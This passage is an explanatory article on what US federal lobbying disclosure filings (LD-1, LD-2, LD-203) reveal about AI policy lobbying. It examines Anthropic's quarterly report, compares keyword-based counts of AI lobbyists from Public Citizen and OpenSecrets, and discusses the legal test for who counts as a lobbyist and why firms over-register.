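# What lobbying disclosure records can and cannot reveal about influence on AI policy

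## What federal lobbying filings record

Lobbying means trying to influence government decisions by communicating with the people who make them. In the United States, organisations that pay people to lobby the federal government must file public reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), a 1995 law that Congress amended in 2007. The number of filers that mention artificial intelligence has grown quickly since 2023. Journalists, advocacy groups and researchers use the reports to estimate who is shaping AI policy and how strongly.

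In a widely repeated estimate for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, counted 3,570 people who reported lobbying on AI issues in 2025, or 26 percent of the 13,699 federal lobbyists. A single mention of AI in a year of other work is enough to be counted. Public Citizen's press release, *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, kept the qualification that these people had reported such lobbying "at least once" in the year. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, wrote that more than one in four lobbyists "are now pushing AI-related agendas", which suggests both a goal and a sustained effort.

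Using that 26 percent to judge who has influence would require knowing what the 3,570 people wanted, how much of their work concerned AI, which officials they reached, and what those officials would have done without the lobbying. How much of this the filings show depends on what the forms contain.

### The Act and its forms

The LDA is meant to let the public look up who pays for federal lobbying, who does it and on what subjects. It does not restrict lobbying. Filers send their forms to the Clerk of the House of Representatives and the Secretary of the Senate, who publish them and jointly advise on how to fill them in. According to the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), neither office can write binding rules or enforce the law; enforcement belongs to the US Attorney for the District of Columbia. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of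 Congress, reviews compliance but notes that its mandate does not require it to determine whether all lobbying was reported.

Federal lobbying is disclosed on three forms. An organisation registers a lobbying relationship on the LD-1, within 45 days of engaging someone to lobby or of that person's second contact with an official, whichever comes earlier. The LD-1 lists the client's name and business, the people who will lobby, and certain backers, such as other organisations that put more than $5,000 a quarter into the lobbying and help to direct it. The registrant then files an LD-2 every quarter, even if there was no activity, until it ends the registration. Twice a year, each registrant and each listed lobbyist separately files an LD-203, which reports contributions totalling $200 or more to any one federal candidate, leadership committee or party committee, along with payments for events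 that honour officials. Counts of AI lobbying rely mainly on the LD-2, because the LD-1 covers the start of a relationship and the LD-203 covers contributions.

Small lobbying operations do not have to register. Under the current thresholds in the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* (2026), a lobbying firm is exempt for any client that pays it $3,500 or less in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists is exempt if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter.

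In lobbying filings, a client is any person or entity that pays someone to lobby on its behalf. The registrant is the organisation that files, or the individual lobbyist if self-employed. A company whose own employees lobby for it is both registrant and client, and those employees are in-house lobbyists. A contract lobbyist works at an outside firm, which registers and reports separately for each client. Records of one company's lobbying can therefore be spread across several documents by different filers. The company's own report includes the fees of its outside firms but not the names of their lobbyists.

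A communication can count as lobbying only if it is made to a covered official. In Congress, covered officials include members and the staff of members, committees and leaders. In the executive branch, they include the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, holders of the most senior appointed posts, generals and admirals, and a class of political appointees known as Schedule C employees. Most career civil servants, including many senior ones, are not covered.

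A lobbying contact is an oral, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about federal policy or another subject listed in the Act. Exceptions include a simple request for a meeting and any communication required by a government contract. Lobbying activities are these contacts plus any research, planning and coordination intended for use in contacts. A person is legally a lobbyist for a client if they make more than one contact for that client and spend at least 20 percent of the time they work for that client on lobbying activities over three months.

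### One report, field by field

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June on 20 July, the day of the deadline. The report is a fairly long in-house LD-2.

Lines 1 to 7 give the filer's name, addresses, contact person, and House and Senate identification numbers, along with the client's name. Organisations that lobby on their own account tick a box marked "Self". OpenAI (2025), for instance, entered OpenAI OpCo, LLC as the client on its report for the fourth quarter of 2025. Lines 8 to 11 give the year and quarter, with boxes to mark an amendment, a final report or a quarter without lobbying.

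Each filing gives a single dollar figure for all the lobbying it describes. An outside firm enters its income from the client on line 12. An organisation with in-house lobbyists enters its total lobbying expenses on line 13 and ticks one of three accounting methods on line 14. Both figures are good-faith estimates, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Anthropic reported $1.97 million, up 26 percent on the quarter before, according to Quartz (2026).

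Each of those pages covers one general issue area, which the filer picks on line 15 from a fixed list of codes. The list has no code for AI. Anthropic used seven codes, for computing, science, defence, health, consumer safety, energy and labour. The words "artificial intelligence" appear on line 16, where the filer describes specific issues in free text. The computing page has 25 entries. Some are as broad as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight", twelve cite a numbered bill, such as the Chip Security Act, and one cites a federal rule on exports of AI technology. The science page repeats all 25 word for word, and every entry on the other five pages comes from the same list. The report has 76 entries on specific issues but only 25 different ones, so an analyst who counted mentions without removing duplicates would make the company's lobbying look about three times as broad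 as the report shows.

Line 17 lists the chambers and agencies that the lobbyists contacted. For computing, science and defence, Anthropic listed the House, the Senate, the White House Office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. For labour it listed the two chambers and the White House Office, and for the other issues it listed only the two chambers. The defence page mentions Pentagon procurement, but line 17 does not list the Pentagon. This omission means that Anthropic reported no lobbying contact there. The company and the department may still have talked, because a conversation with a career official, or one that a contract requires, is not a lobbying contact.

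Line 18 lists the individuals who acted as lobbyists in the issue area. Anthropic's report has 34 entries on these lines but only seven people, all of whom appear on the computing page and two on the consumer page. Each name has a space beside it for any post in the past 20 years that made the person a covered official, and every space in the report is empty. The empty spaces are weak evidence about anyone's career, because a registrant has to fill in the space only when it first lists a person for a given client. Fierce Government Relations, an outside firm, filled it in for a former White House aide in its *Lobbying Registration* (2025) for Anthropic.

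Line 19 records any foreign entity's interest in the issues. The remaining lines contain updates to the registration and any convictions of the listed lobbyists for offences such as bribery or fraud.

### What the form has no field for

The LD-2 has no line for a client's position. Anthropic's entry for the AI OVERWATCH Act reads "matters related to export controls and distillation" (distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another), and a company on the opposite side of the bill could have written the same words. The Clerk of the House tells filers that a bill number alone is inadequate and that a reader must be able to understand the issue from the text without looking anything up. But a filer can describe an issue specifically without saying what it wants done about it. Sometimes the wording does show the aim, as in the guidance's example of lobbying on a "temporary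 tariff suspension for chemical X". The instructions expect a desired outcome only on line 19, which covers foreign entities, and the model entry there describes one that "would benefit from" a particular result.

The filings also omit the names of the officials contacted and the manner of contact. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that company lobbyists "met with" lawmakers in both chambers and with executive branch officials. The filing alone shows only that the lobbyists contacted those institutions, and a contact could be an email to a committee aide. The computing page lists seven lobbyists and five institutions but doesn't show which lobbyists contacted which institutions, or about which of the 25 issues.

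The filings do not show how often lobbyists contacted officials, because one telephone call and fifty meetings produce the same entry on line 17. There is no field for hours either. A registrant names every lobbyist who did any lobbying work for the client in the quarter, whether or not that person contacted an official. In an example from the guidance, a lobbyist who works nearly full-time for a client from January to March and then makes a single contact between April and June must be named on both quarterly reports.

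Lobbying reports don't divide spending by issue, so Anthropic's gives only a single total. Some analysts make an assumption about how the money was divided. Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC*, a profile drawn from lobbying filings, splits the amount on each filing evenly among its issues. Dividing Anthropic's $1.97 million this way among its seven issue areas would assign about $281,000 to each. Health care, with one entry and three lobbyists, would then appear to have cost as much as computing, with 25 entries and seven lobbyists. That is hard to believe, but the report doesn't contain the information needed for a more accurate split.

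### Four measures

Analysts use these fields to count people, clients, lobbyist-client pairs and dollars. They count each person named on line 18 once, however many reports the name appears in, and do the same for client organisations. A pair is one lobbyist working for one client. Anthropic's report, taken alone, yields seven people, one client, seven pairs and $1.97 million. A contract lobbyist who lobbied on AI for five companies would add one person and five pairs to the national totals.

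The choice of what to count also affects the measured growth in AI lobbying. By Tanglis and O'Grady's figures, the number of people lobbying on AI rose by 168 percent between 2022 and 2025, the number of clients by 237 percent (from 304 to 1,024), and the number of lobbyist-client pairs by 265 percent (from 1,672 to 6,110). Tanglis and O'Grady prefer pairs, which they call "lobbyist activity", because a count of people does not change when a lobbyist goes from five AI clients to ten, and a count of clients does not change when a company goes from two lobbyists to twenty. This is a fair reason to prefer pairs, but they still do not measure the amount of work. A lobbyist who touched on AI for a client once in the year counts as one pair, and so does a lobbyist who worked on nothing else for that client.

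Published figures on lobbying spending either estimate the amount spent on AI or give a company's total. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimates that AI-related lobbying came to almost $130 million in 2025. Company totals are easier to obtain and more common in the news. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of a watchdog group, put OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined for the third quarter of 2026. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm. These totals cover all of a company's federal lobbying, and Meta lobbies on many issues besides AI. Ranking organizations by their number of AI lobbyists gives a different order. For 2025, Tanglis and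 O'Grady ranked the US Chamber of Commerce first with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

### Activity, resources and influence

Writers use these figures to support claims about activity, resources and influence, often without saying when they switch from one to another. Activity is what lobbyists did, and counts of people, clients and pairs give a rough measure of it. Resources are what an organisation could draw on. Reported dollars are only a partial guide to resources, since a rich company may spend a small fraction of what it could afford.

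Influence is the difference an actor makes to a policy outcome. Higher spending does not necessarily mean more influence. POGO observes that spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 61 percent higher than a year earlier, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. Companies in that position may be spending more because they are losing influence.

Tanglis and O'Grady infer influence from activity when they write that the surge in AI lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their evidence is that the number of lobbyists rose and that Congress, as of early 2026, had not regulated AI in any meaningful way. But the number of AI lobbyists stayed near 1,300 from 2020, when their data begin, until 2022, and Congress did not regulate AI in those years either. Demand for rules may have been weaker then, and Congress might have acted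 after 2023 without the surge. Showing that the surge prevented regulation would require knowing what the lobbyists asked for and whether any draft or vote changed because they asked. Lobbyists do not have to report either on the LD-2.

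## When a filing counts as AI lobbying

None of the U.S. House of Representatives' 79 lobbying issue codes is for AI, so analysts look for AI filings by searching the free text on line 16 for keywords. The filing instructions in the House's *Page Two* require that text to list the specific issues "actually lobbied" during the quarter, but filers choose their own words, and the number of filings found varies with the keywords used.

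### Public Citizen's search

For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady searched the reports in the House Clerk's database from 2020 through 2025. They flagged a report if it mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and systems, or data centers. They also searched for variants such as "A.I." and a few other terms, including "large language model" and "facial recognition". When a parent company and a subsidiary both lobbied, Tanglis and O'Grady counted them as one, so the self-driving car company Waymo counts as part of Google.

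The table gives their yearly counts. The total for all federal lobbyists comes from OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in US politics.

| Year | People lobbying on AI | All federal lobbyists | Share | Clients lobbying on AI | People lobbying on data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11,530 | 11% | 315 | 61 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 12,189 | 10% | 283 | 57 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 12,663 | 11% | 304 | 68 |
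| 2023 | 2,210 | 12,913 | 17% | 594 | 74 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 13,028 | 24% | 821 | 153 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 13,699 | 26% | 1,024 | 406 |

The number of people lobbying on AI rose by 168 percent in three years, but growth slowed in 2025. The number rose by 878 in 2023, 891 in 2024 and 469 in 2025. Data center lobbying, by contrast, hardly changed until 2023, doubled in 2024 and grew by more than two and a half times in 2025.

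Calculating growth from the counts is safer than copying the published percentages. In the PDF of their report, Tanglis and O'Grady say the number of data center lobbyists has risen 497 percent since 2022, which is correct for an increase from 68 to 406. In the web version, they put the same rise at 449 percent. That is the increase from the 2023 figure of 74, so the web version seems to describe two years of growth as three. The 2023 figure also differs between sources, since Moore gives it as 78.

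About 90 percent of the people counted for 2025 had mentioned AI itself in some form. The other 10 percent, roughly 360 people, were counted only because they mentioned broader terms such as "data centers". Without them, the share of federal lobbyists working on AI would be about 23 percent instead of 26.

Tanglis and O'Grady also compare AI with the official issue areas. With 3,570 lobbyists, AI would have ranked fourth in 2025, behind the federal budget, taxes and health, and ahead of defence. They warn that the comparison is not like-for-like, a caveat Moore left out when repeating the ranking. Their search found mentions of AI on pages filed under any of the 79 codes, whereas the defence figure covers only people who filed under the defence code. Searching the free text for "defense" would probably also find people who filed under aerospace, intelligence or the budget, which might put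 defence back ahead of AI.

### Why the counts for 2022 differ by a factor of two

OpenSecrets has published its own counts of organisations that lobby on AI, which many news reports cite. According to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenSecrets searched the disclosure forms for only two terms, "AI" and "artificial intelligence". Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, gives 158 organisations for 2022 and 451 for 2023. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* gives OpenSecrets' 2023 figure as 460, an increase of over 190 percent, which is consistent with a 2022 count of 158. Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gives 458 for 2023 and 648 for 2024. The 2023 figures may differ slightly because of late or amended reports.

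Some press coverage misreads these numbers. Tech Edition describes the change from 458 to 648 as a 141 percent increase, but 648 is 141 percent of 458, so the increase is 41 percent. The article also applies the 141 percent to spending, although the figures count organisations. ABC News, writing before the November 2024 election, reported that the number of organisations "grew slightly to 462 in 2024". This understates the growth, because an organisation joins the yearly count with its first mention of AI and stays in it until December, so the total was still rising. By the middle of the year it had passed 550.

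Public Citizen counted 304 clients for 2022, almost twice OpenSecrets' count of 158 organisations. An earlier Public Citizen study, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024), helps to explain the gap. It searched the same House database for "artificial intelligence", "(AI)", "autonomous" and "facial recognition", but not for data centers, and then removed false matches.

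| Search | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets: AI only | 158 | 451 to 460 | 648 |
| Public Citizen's 2024 study: AI, "autonomous", "facial recognition" | 272 | 566 | not covered |
| Public Citizen's 2026 study: AI, autonomous vehicles and systems, data centers, a few others | 304 | 594 | 821 |

Tanglis and O'Grady say adding data centers made their figures for past years higher than those in the 2024 study. For 2022, the increase is 32 clients, out of a gap of 146 between Public Citizen's count and OpenSecrets'. Most of the other 114 were probably organisations that wrote about self-driving vehicles or facial recognition without using the term AI. The two groups may also treat subsidiaries differently, so only a comparison of their client lists could confirm what explains the rest of the gap.

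The gap between the two counts stays fairly steady, at 146 organisations in 2022, about 140 in 2023 and 173 in 2024. It fell from nearly half of Public Citizen's total in 2022 to about a fifth in 2024 because the total grew so much. The two sources therefore show similar increases in the number of organisations but very different growth rates. From 2022 to 2024, OpenSecrets' figure rose by 490 organisations, or 310 percent, and Public Citizen's by 517, or 170 percent. An analyst can use either source to say how many more organisations now report lobbying on AI, but the percentage increase depends mainly on whether self-driving cars and facial recognition counted as AI before 2023.

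### False positives and false negatives

A keyword search can return filings for lobbying that was not about AI in the sense the analyst means (false positives) and miss filings for lobbying that was (false negatives). Whether a match is a false positive depends on the research question. General Motors, which had 30 lobbyists in Public Citizen's count for 2023, belongs in a study of AI in all its uses, but if its filings mention only self-driving cars, it does not belong in a study of rules for advanced language models.

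Hillier, working at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, describes trying to sort AI filings by topic in *Feeling the Elephant*. Hillier downloaded LD-2 reports from the Senate's database and charted them by policy issue and type of organisation, with "mixed" results. The chart left out several important subjects, including child safety and federal preemption of state AI laws, because searches for them returned too much unrelated material or because filers had listed many subjects together.

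One filing in the chart reports work that the lobbying firm West Front Strategies did for Microsoft in the last quarter of 2024, for $60,000. The entry that matched the search covers seven subjects:

- emerging technologies
- artificial intelligence
- cloud computing
- supply chain security
- Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post
- privacy
- government surveillance and data collection

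The three lobbyists on this filing belong in a count of people who reported lobbying on AI at least once. But the filing is almost useless for measuring how much work went into AI, which could have taken up most of the quarter or one sentence of one meeting. It also doesn't show that all three lobbyists worked on AI, since any of them may have worked only on the other six subjects.

Hillier's chart placed the filing under Big Tech lobbying on "Safety and Risk", but none of the text Hillier quotes from it mentions safety or risk. The closest phrase is "supply chain security", which may have nothing to do with the dangers of AI. So a chart can correctly count a filing as AI lobbying and still put it under the wrong topic.

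The word "safety" is also ambiguous. Hillier notes that it can refer to protecting children from harmful content or to preventing harm from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and that a technology company might well lobby on both. Filings from 2026 contain both meanings. Anthropic reported lobbying on AI safety standards in the second quarter, according to Axios. In the first quarter, Meta and Google lobbied on bills about children's online safety, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Counting both as "AI safety lobbying" would combine two different policy debates. But excluding every mention of children could leave out AI lobbying, because a bill on children's safety may cover chatbots.

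The error rate for the search term "preemption" changes over time. Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Hillier found that nearly all the earlier filings that matched the term concerned financial institutions, because preemption became a prominent AI issue only in mid-2025. That summer, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Since then, a growing share of the matches may have concerned AI. A chart of "preemption" filings through 2025 would therefore mix banking law in the earlier years with AI policy in the later ones, so its trend line would be a poor measure of AI lobbying.

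False negatives are harder to study, because an analyst has to look for them among the filings that did not match. For example, Tanglis and O'Grady left "energy infrastructure" out of their search because it also covers pipelines, power lines and much else, though some filers probably used the phrase for work on data centers. Anthropic's filing for the first quarter of 2026 lists energy infrastructure and permitting. Its lobbyists would still count as AI lobbyists, because the filing mentions AI elsewhere, but that phrase alone would not make them count as data center lobbyists. A power company that wrote only "energy infrastructure" would not appear in either count.

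A search can miss lobbying on computer chips in the same way. Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China were among the most contested AI issues of 2025. The lobbying firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck said its work for Nvidia concerned matters "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). That phrase contains none of the terms that Tanglis and O'Grady name, so a search would find the filing only if another part of it mentioned AI.

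Lobbying on antitrust, patents or copyright can affect AI even when the filing doesn't mention it. West Front's filing for Microsoft had two further entries, one on antitrust and competition policy and the other on two patent bills, and Hillier's search missed both. Hillier thinks both are "almost certainly" relevant to AI, but adds that including every filing on competition policy would make the chart useless. Copyright law affects whether companies may train models on books and films without permission. A search for AI would find OpenAI's filing for the first quarter of 2026, which refers to "AI and copyright", but would miss one from a publisher that lobbied on the same dispute and wrote only "copyright".

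Adding keywords reduces missed filings but increases false matches. Bloomberg Government used 33 terms, including "big data", "internet of things", "robotics" and "smart glasses", to find the lobbying firms with the most AI work. Someone lobbying on privacy rules for smart glasses would count as working on AI. The list does not include data centers, however, so it is broader than Public Citizen's in some ways and narrower in others.

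Tanglis and O'Grady write that any search for specific phrases "will result in an undercount", and such a search does miss filings that concern AI without using the chosen words. But it also includes filings like Microsoft's, in which AI may have played only a small part, so the total could easily be too high as a measure of sustained work on AI. Finding out which error is larger would require reading a random sample of filings, including some that did not match the search, and Public Citizen gives no such error rates.

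### New work or new wording

Even an error-free search would not show how much of the growth in reported AI lobbying since 2022 was new activity. Some lobbyists may be doing the same work for the same clients but now describing it as AI. Adam Kovacevich heads Chamber of Progress, a technology lobbying group whose partners include OpenAI and Apple. He told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had lobbied on technology policy in the past had probably "rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

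The remark is informed opinion from someone inside the industry, who gave no figure. It also concerns how lobbyists present themselves, and a firm can advertise its AI expertise without changing what it writes in its filings. Still, firms have a reason to use the term. Mike Hettinger, who runs a small lobbying firm, told Bloomberg Government that saying "AI" gets a lot of people in Congress "to jump".

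Other lobbyists describe a change in the work itself. Greta Joynes of Brownstein said that AI had not come up in her work two years earlier and that she now discussed it every day. Elizabeth Frazee of TwinLogic Strategies said her firm was working on AI with almost every client. Frazee's comment could mean that AI had created new problems for those clients, or that the firm had started using the term for problems they already had.

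Other clients had never lobbied before, so relabelling cannot explain their filings. An article on the website of the lobbying firm Mehlman Consulting mentions Geminus.AI as a first-time federal lobbying client. But an organisation that is new to AI lobbying has often lobbied on other issues before. Public Citizen's 2024 study cites an OpenSecrets finding that more than 330 of the organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023 had not done so in 2022. The study also found that 15 of the 20 biggest spenders on federal lobbying had lobbied on AI in 2023, and organisations of that size usually have long-standing lobbying operations. Even a new client can represent established interests. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group launched in November 2025, will count as a new client if it registers, although its members include Meta, Microsoft and Google.

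Between 2022 and 2025 the number of people lobbying on AI rose by 2,238, while the number of federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036, so the number who did not mention AI must have fallen by about 1,200. The growth therefore can't consist simply of AI specialists joining an otherwise unchanged profession. Either existing lobbyists began to mention AI, or newcomers who mentioned it replaced people who had left. The yearly totals don't show how much of the growth was relabelling, because an existing lobbyist who starts to mention AI may have taken on new AI work, as Joynes did.

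Line 17, which lists the institutions contacted, covers everything on an issue page, so it doesn't show which of them a lobbyist contacted about AI. Public Citizen's 2024 study found that the number of lobbyists reporting AI-related contact with the White House rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI. The rise may reflect lobbying over the order, but a lobbyist who had contacted the White House about privacy for years would also have joined the count as soon as the word "AI" appeared on the same page.

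A better test would follow the same lobbyist-client pairs over time. Since the number of pairs that mentioned AI rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, at least 4,438 of the 2025 pairs had not mentioned it in 2022. An analyst could look up each of those pairs in the earlier filings. Some would involve a client that had never lobbied before, and others an established client that had hired another lobbyist. In the rest, the lobbyist would already have been working for the client without mentioning AI, and only these pairs could reflect relabelling.

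For those pairs, the analyst would compare the old text with the new. Suppose West Front had already lobbied for Microsoft in 2022, and its reports listed cloud computing, Section 230 and privacy in the same words as in 2024. If the fee was similar and "artificial intelligence" was the only addition, it would be a reasonable guess that the firm had relabelled existing work. New AI bills, more lobbyists or contact with additional agencies would suggest new work. The comparison could still mislead, because a lobbyist who wrote "emerging technologies" in 2022 may already have been discussing AI.

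Reading thousands of filings this way would be slow, but a language model could do much of it. Unlike a keyword search, a model can consider the whole filing, including who the client is. It could infer that "preemption" in a bank's filing probably concerns banking law, or that "energy infrastructure" in a filing for the Data Center Coalition probably concerns data centers. People would need to check its judgements by classifying a random sample of filings themselves. They would need a separate sample for each year, because the meaning of words such as "preemption" shifts.

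Before the current generation of models, Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, trained several kinds of text classifier to predict from a bill's text whether anyone had reported lobbying on it. Accuracy reached 88 percent for bills that had attracted more intense lobbying. The classifiers also identified many bills with no reported lobbying as likely targets, and Slobozhan and colleagues suggest that such predictions could help to enforce the LDA. A prediction can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that lobbying took place, since some of these bills will be false positives. The same caution would apply to a model that sorted filings by subject. It might correctly classify Microsoft's entry as partly about AI, but it couldn't determine from the text how much of the $60,000 paid for work on AI.

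## Who counts as a lobbyist, and why firms list more people than they must

Analysts count the lobbyists in AI filings by counting the names on line 18. Some people who lobby regularly are missing from that line because they don't meet the legal definition of a lobbyist, while others are listed even though they don't meet it.

### The legal test

The law defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact for a client, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over three months.

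It is easy to make more than one contact. In an example from the Clerk of the House, a lobbyist who calls one official in the morning and another in the afternoon about the same bill has made two contacts. Conversations with one official on different days normally count separately, though a call that is interrupted and resumed may count once. The contacts don't have to fall in the same quarter.

The 20 percent threshold is a share of the time a person works for a given client, not of their total working time. In 2009 the president of a small lobbying firm asked a compliance lawyer whether employees who spent less than a fifth of their total time on lobbying could stay unregistered. McGuireWoods' *A Question of Ethics* answered that the threshold applies to each client separately.

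This makes the test much easier to meet for an outside consultant than for an employee. Suppose a consultant works ten hours for a client in a quarter and spends two of them on lobbying, including two calls to Senate staff. That is 20 percent of the time, so the consultant is a lobbyist for that client. An employee who works full-time for one organisation works about 520 hours a quarter and would have to spend 104 of them on lobbying to count as a lobbyist in law.

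Even frequent contact with officials does not prove that someone must register as a lobbyist. Andy Stern, then president of a large trade union, stopped registering in 2007. Two advocacy groups asked for an investigation in 2009, citing 22 visits to the White House in eight months. In Roll Call's *A Lobbyist Might Not Be a ‘Lobbyist,’ but Needs to Be Careful* (2010), the lawyer C. Simon Davidson pointed out that the groups' letter did not show whether lobbying took up 20 percent of Stern's time at the union.

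Calculating the share takes some judgement, and two careful firms could reach different figures for the same work, because preparation counts only if the person intends it for use in contacts. Following a bill's progress counts if the person expects to lobby on it later, but reporting back on a finished campaign probably does not. Time spent requesting a meeting counts if the request supports a lobbying contact.

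An organisation with an in-house lobbyist has to register only if its lobbying expenses also exceed a threshold. That threshold rose from $14,000 to $16,000 a quarter in 2025, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025). Spending on the work of people who are not lobbyists can count towards it. In one official example, a trade association spends $8,500 on a lobbyist's activities and another $8,500 on those of a colleague who helps but doesn't qualify as a lobbyist. The total is $17,000, so the association must register.

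A small nonprofit can easily stay under the limit. If its only policy employee costs $100,000 a year and spends 25 percent of their time on lobbying, the nonprofit's lobbying expenses are $6,250 a quarter before overheads. The employee passes the 20 percent test, but the nonprofit does not have to register, so the employee's name need not appear in any filing.

In another official example, two lawyers at a law firm work for the same client. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and makes some lobbying contacts. The other spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying but makes no contacts. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however much it earns from the work.

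If the lawyer at 25 percent then called two covered officials, he would become a lobbyist, and the firm would have to register if its income from the lobbying exceeded $3,500 a quarter. The firm should list him but not his colleague, because registrants do not report people who do some lobbying but are not expected to meet the definition of a lobbyist. Listing her too would be over-registration, which means listing people who do not meet the definition.

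The 20 percent test applies when a firm first registers someone, not to each later report, so listing someone who did little lobbying in a quarter is not in itself over-registration.

### Why firms list extra names

In an online debate about AI lobbying, one practitioner said that firms often register anyone who does outreach on a project, whether or not they meet the federal thresholds. The practitioner gave no figures, but a rule from the Clerk of the House also shows that over-registration happens. It requires people whom a registrant lists "in an abundance of caution" to file the twice-yearly contribution report like any other listed lobbyist.

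The best-documented reason firms list more people than they must is caution. Knowingly failing to comply with the Act can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and doing so corruptly can bring up to five years in prison. Congress added the criminal penalties in 2007, along with stricter disclosure rules. Ethics lawyers then encouraged anyone who might be lobbying to register, according to HuffPost's *No Less Lobbying, But Less Disclosure In Obama's First Year*.

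But prosecution is rare. HuffPost reported in early 2010 that the Secretary of the Senate had referred more than 8,000 possible violations to the Justice Department since the Act took effect, and that only three had led to enforcement actions. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the latest of the agency's annual audits, reports no civil or criminal enforcement actions in 2025. The office responsible mostly uses emails, letters and phone calls to get missing reports filed. Fear of prison probably doesn't explain many of the extra names today, though a law firm may still worry about its reputation.

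A firm can also avoid having to measure or guess how people spend their time by listing everyone who might qualify as a lobbyist. Davidson advised that, except in obvious cases, a firm can be sure whether someone falls below 20 percent only by recording the time they spend on lobbying activities. A firm with many clients would need such records for every employee and every client, and many firms seem not to have them. *Lobbying Moves into the Shadows* (2013) quotes a researcher named Auble, who said that the threshold rested "largely on the honor system" and that many lobbyists on retainer had to estimate.

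Firms may also list a whole team. A registration names the people the firm expects to lobby, and some of them may later do little. Patton Boggs, then a large lobbying firm, said it had always served its clients "with a team" (*The Curious Cases of Vanishing Lobbyists*, Roll Call, 2013). This shows that several people worked for each client, but not that any of them fell short of the test for a lobbyist.

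Advertising is another plausible motive, but there is less evidence for it. Clients and journalists can look up how many lobbyists a firm has on a subject, and a longer list makes its practice look bigger. But a firm can advertise its staff on its website without giving them extra paperwork.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Shadow Lobbyists Run Rampant in the Swamp* reports that large Washington lobbying firms have only 3.8 unregistered lobbyists for every 100 registered ones. This low ratio is consistent with firms listing nearly everyone who might qualify. But firms that apply the legal test accurately could have the same ratio, so it doesn't show that anyone was listed unnecessarily.

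### Reasons to stay off the list

Being listed also has drawbacks. On each contribution report (LD-203), a listed lobbyist must certify that they have not knowingly broken the congressional rules on gifts and travel. The 2007 law introduced this form and made lobbying reports quarterly instead of half-yearly. When President Obama took office in January 2009, he placed restrictions on lobbyists joining his administration, and that September the administration barred them from federal advisory boards.

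Crowell & Moring's *Revisions to Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2009), a law firm alert, says that Obama's rules and the new contribution reports had led organisations to amend earlier filings and remove people "incorrectly listed as lobbyists". This is some of the most direct evidence of over-registration, because it comes from lawyers who advised on such filings. However, the alert gives no numbers, and an organisation that wanted to hide a real lobbyist would also have called the listing a mistake.

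Ellen Miller, who ran the Sunlight Foundation, a group that campaigns for government transparency, gave HuffPost a similar account. Miller deregistered shortly after the 2008 election because, she said, "I wasn't lobbying", and because being registered might have closed off chances to talk to people. If so, a count of registered lobbyists before the election included at least one person who was not lobbying.

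The number of people leaving the register rose sharply after the 2007 law. According to HuffPost's *Obama's Anti-Lobbyist Policies Not Pushing Lobbying Underground After All* (2010), 548 lobbyists deregistered in 2007, 3,627 in 2008 and 1,467 in 2009. The figures come from the Center for Responsive Politics (now OpenSecrets) and the watchdog group OMB Watch. In November 2009, the two groups had reported 1,418 deregistrations in the second quarter of that year and blamed Obama's policies. They retracted the finding seven months later, after realizing that most of the departures had come in 2008, before Obama took office.

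The mistake arose partly because the forms had no box for a person who had stopped lobbying altogether. They had only a line for naming people who no longer worked for a particular client, so someone with five clients would have to be removed from five lists. The Center suggested a separate registration form that would give each lobbyist an ID (Adams, 2010, *New Report Finds that Lobbyists' Deregistration Peaked in 2008*).

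The timing points to the 2007 law as a main cause but does not rule out an effect from Obama's rules. The people who deregistered in 2009 had been active more recently than those who left in 2008, which suggests that some of the 2008 departures were just firms clearing out old names. The 2007 law may also have encouraged firms to list people because of its penalties, and then to remove the same people because of its paperwork.

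The Center examined 1,700 people who stopped reporting lobbying between 2011 and 2012 and found that 46 percent still had the same employer, according to Roll Call's *Lobbying Without a Trace* (2013). Some of them may have kept lobbying without reporting it, and some may have moved to other work there. Others may never have met the 20 percent test, in which case removing them made the register more accurate. Telling these groups apart would take records of how they spent their time before and after they stopped reporting.

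### Taking a name off

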